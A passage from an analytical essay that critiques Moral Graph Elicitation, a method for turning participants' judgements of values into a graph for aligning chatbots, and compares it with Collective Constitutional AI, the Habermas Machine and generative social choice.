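A leads D two to one on direct votes, but D wins because A's support passes to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. You ask everyone to name the best person they know for it, then ask each person named the same question, instead of having everyone vote for a candidate.

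The Meaning Alignment Institute had earlier made the same argument using an example with three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice regards Betty as wise about this subject, Alice's support can reasonably pass to Carla.

This argument is weak because the arrows record what a majority thought of a story, which Betty may not have read, rather than Betty's own judgement. Alice endorsed Betty's card, but she may not trust Betty to choose between other cards. The two arrows may also come from largely different groups of people. If 60% accept the step from B to A and 60% accept the step from A to D, as few as 20% may accept both. The value maps drawn from laddering interviews have the same weakness.

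Indirect support deserves more trust when both arrows concern the same context and the same underlying good. If people judge curiosity a better way to achievement than discipline, and judge family closeness better than curiosity for some other reason, it doesn't follow that closeness is the better way to achievement. The obvious check is to show people a story that goes straight from B to D. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity, which they think holds for at least one step, and say that it needs more research.

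PageRank also gives strange results when a card has more than one improvement. Add a fifth card, E, and an arrow from A to E. A now splits its support equally between D and E, so they score 0.24 each while A scores 0.30. A is back in first place because participants found a second card that is wiser than A. This isn't a problem for web pages, because a link doesn't mean that the linked page should replace the one linking to it. MGE could avoid the problem by ruling out any card that a majority has judged less wise than another in the same context, though it would then need a way to choose between D and E.

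The Institute also proposed a setting for how far along the arrows to count support. At the lowest setting, only direct votes count and A wins the four-card example, but D wins at a higher setting, so whoever chooses the setting could determine which card wins. The Institute suggested looking for a setting at which the model is wiser than most people would have voted for but still seems grounded in what they contributed.

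### The graph from the trial

The trial's graph linked 85 values with 100 arrows and contained one small cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that people agree about wisdom far more than about politics. The Institute reports many instances in which a Republican and a Democrat with different values both judged a third value wiser than their own. That is encouraging, but each instance requires only two people, so having many doesn't show that the two parties agree overall.

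The researchers also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked, 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers describe these people as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think the position is fair and still prefer their own value. People may also have said yes partly because they liked seeing a value ranked below theirs. Showing some participants an invented position would reveal how many accept any position.

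The designers hoped that the values of people with relevant experience would rank highest without anyone choosing the experts in advance. To test this afterwards, they used a language model to find the 60 participants who had mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and counted them as experts. As they added arrows from more participants, "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among these experts, rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the order by direct votes.

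If that pattern is general, it is an advantage over voting, where a few people with experience are easily outnumbered. But the evidence is the history of one card, which the researchers picked because it was common among the people they had labelled experts. Only about 13 of those 60 people produced it. A fair test would follow all 20 of the experts' values and see whether they rose more than cards from everyone else.

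The label is also very broad. It might well cover the Christian woman with the "Religious Adherence" card, since she had once been ready to have an abortion. If GPT-4 overused autonomy when it wrote the cards, it may have done the same in the stories, which would have helped "Informed Autonomy" rise.

### Stories written to persuade

GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who say the narrator became wiser may be judging the values or just responding to how the story is told. The narrator starts out exhausted and ends up fulfilled, so readers are unlikely to say the narrator became less wise.

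One could easily write the opposite story, in which someone follows every new interest, finishes nothing and feels like a failure. Then a patient teacher shows her how to practise for half an hour a day, and she learns the piano. If people also agree that she became wiser, the direction of the arrow between discipline and curiosity depends on which story they read. Researchers could give each version to half of the participants and keep only the arrows that appear in both groups. They could also vary the quality of the writing, since it shouldn't affect which value people judge to be wiser.

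Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this weakness and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real accounts from users' own conversations. Real accounts would be better evidence that the change happens, though people who regret a change may be less keen to write about it.

In the method's defence, participants could say no, and the stories partly serve the purpose of deliberation by giving people a reason to consider. In the survey afterwards, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These are good results for 15 minutes online, but they would be just as high if the stories had persuaded people of something false.

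### Real conflicts of interest

The designers accept that MGE isn't suited to every dispute. They expect political questions about who wins and who loses to show up as cycles, because each group will claim that its own value is the wiser one. In these cases, they want the process to fail openly and the dispute to go to another method, such as voting or separate personalised models. In the trial, they ignored the arrows in the one cycle they found.

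Admitting failure is more sensible than inventing a consensus, but cycles are an unreliable sign of failure. If one group is always in the majority, its arrows all point the same way and no cycle appears. Suppose 80% of the students using the college chatbot are well off, and they judge that saving the reader's time is wiser than checking whether she can afford to go. The graph would look coherent even though poorer students would lose out.

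The designers reply that participants judge what is wise, not what suits them, and can recognise wisdom in people whose lives differ from their own. Their example is a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose card others would see as wiser than their own approach. The students could easily judge this way too. One who doesn't want to read about grants may still agree that a good adviser asks about money. The moral graph would then protect poorer students where pooled votes wouldn't. The Institute said in 2023 that it wasn't certain this would happen, and the trial didn't test it on a question where a majority had something to lose.

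Some conflicts involve more than competing interests. A participant who believes that abortion kills a child won't see "Informed Autonomy" as clarifying what she cared about. Both sides may accept some other value, such as making sure the girl isn't acting out of fear, but a shared value isn't guaranteed in every dispute. Klingefjord and colleagues say they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4 chose which cards to compare by looking for pairs where one might improve on the other, so participants may never have been asked about the sharpest disagreements.

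Where the graph contains no recommendation, the designers leave the matter to the model's discretion. In practice, the model's earlier training determines what it does, so the company still decides.

### Three other ways to combine answers

Anthropic used Polis with about 1,000 Americans in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The company turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow in training. In a 2024 paper, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written itself. The model based on the public's statements showed less bias on tests covering nine social dimensions and did about equally well on language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness.

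The experiment shows that developers can build public input into a working model without making the model worse. It doesn't show that the model follows the public's values in hard cases. A principle that most people can accept may be too vague to decide between the church reply and the clinic reply. This vagueness is the designers' main complaint about constitutions.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for small groups. Members first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and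 colleagues report that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards.

This system keeps its predictions of each member's preferences separate until the vote, instead of blending everyone into one average rater. Members can also object to the result in their own words. But each statement it produces covers only a handful of people, so a chatbot company would have to combine thousands of them or find a way to run the process with a much larger group.

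For the third method, *Generative Social Choice* (2023) replaces the single answer with a short list of statements meant to represent people's views in proportion to how common they are. Roughly, if the list has five places, any fifth of the participants who share a view should have a statement that fits it. A language model estimates how much each participant would like any new statement, and writes statements to suit particular groups. The researchers condensed the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy into five statements, then surveyed another 100 people to check them. In an earlier pilot about personalising chatbots, 93 of 100 people felt mostly or perfectly represented by its five statements. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), uses ordinary text about each person instead of the detailed survey the first version needed.

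| Method | What people supply | How it combines their answers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | Votes between replies | Roughly a Borda count | A score for any reply |
| MGE | Cards and judgements of stories | Majority arrows and PageRank | A winning card for each context |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes on them | Broad support across groups | One list of principles |
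| Habermas Machine | Opinions and criticisms | Predicted rankings and a voting rule | One statement per group |
| Generative social choice | Opinions in their own words | Proportional representation | Several statements |

Proportional lists show disagreement most accurately, since they include a minority's view beside the majority's. But the chatbot can send the girl only one reply at a time, and a list of five positions on abortion doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what position should guide that reply. The list could still help a developer notice that a reply ignores a fifth of the public, which neither a Borda score nor a winning card would reveal.

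### Training a model on the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to use the graph to train a model. In the first, software identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the winning card, then people or a language model rate possible replies by how well they follow it. The second has a model write a reply for each card that applies and treats replies based on wiser cards as preferred. Both methods produce ratings or comparisons of replies, so the moral graph would change where the judgements come from but leave much of the usual training process in place.

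There appears to be no published comparison of a model trained on a moral graph with one trained on preference ratings. Klingefjord's grant proposal in *Wise AI* promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The final report gives no results and says the money came from other sources.

The closest thing to a test is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model released in 2024. It was trained on synthetic conversations and marks the parts of its replies that a particular value inspired. But the attentional policies came from a chain of prompts to a language model, not from the participants' graph. Even if users loved the model, that would be evidence for training on explicit values but wouldn't show whether the public's arrows add anything.

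A useful comparison would train three copies of the same model, the first on preference ratings, the second on the winning cards in a moral graph, and the third on the card that most participants chose directly in each context, with no stories and no PageRank. Users would compare the three models' replies to new messages without knowing which model wrote each one, and people with relevant experience would judge the replies separately. If the second model did no better than the third, developers could keep the interviews and drop the graph.
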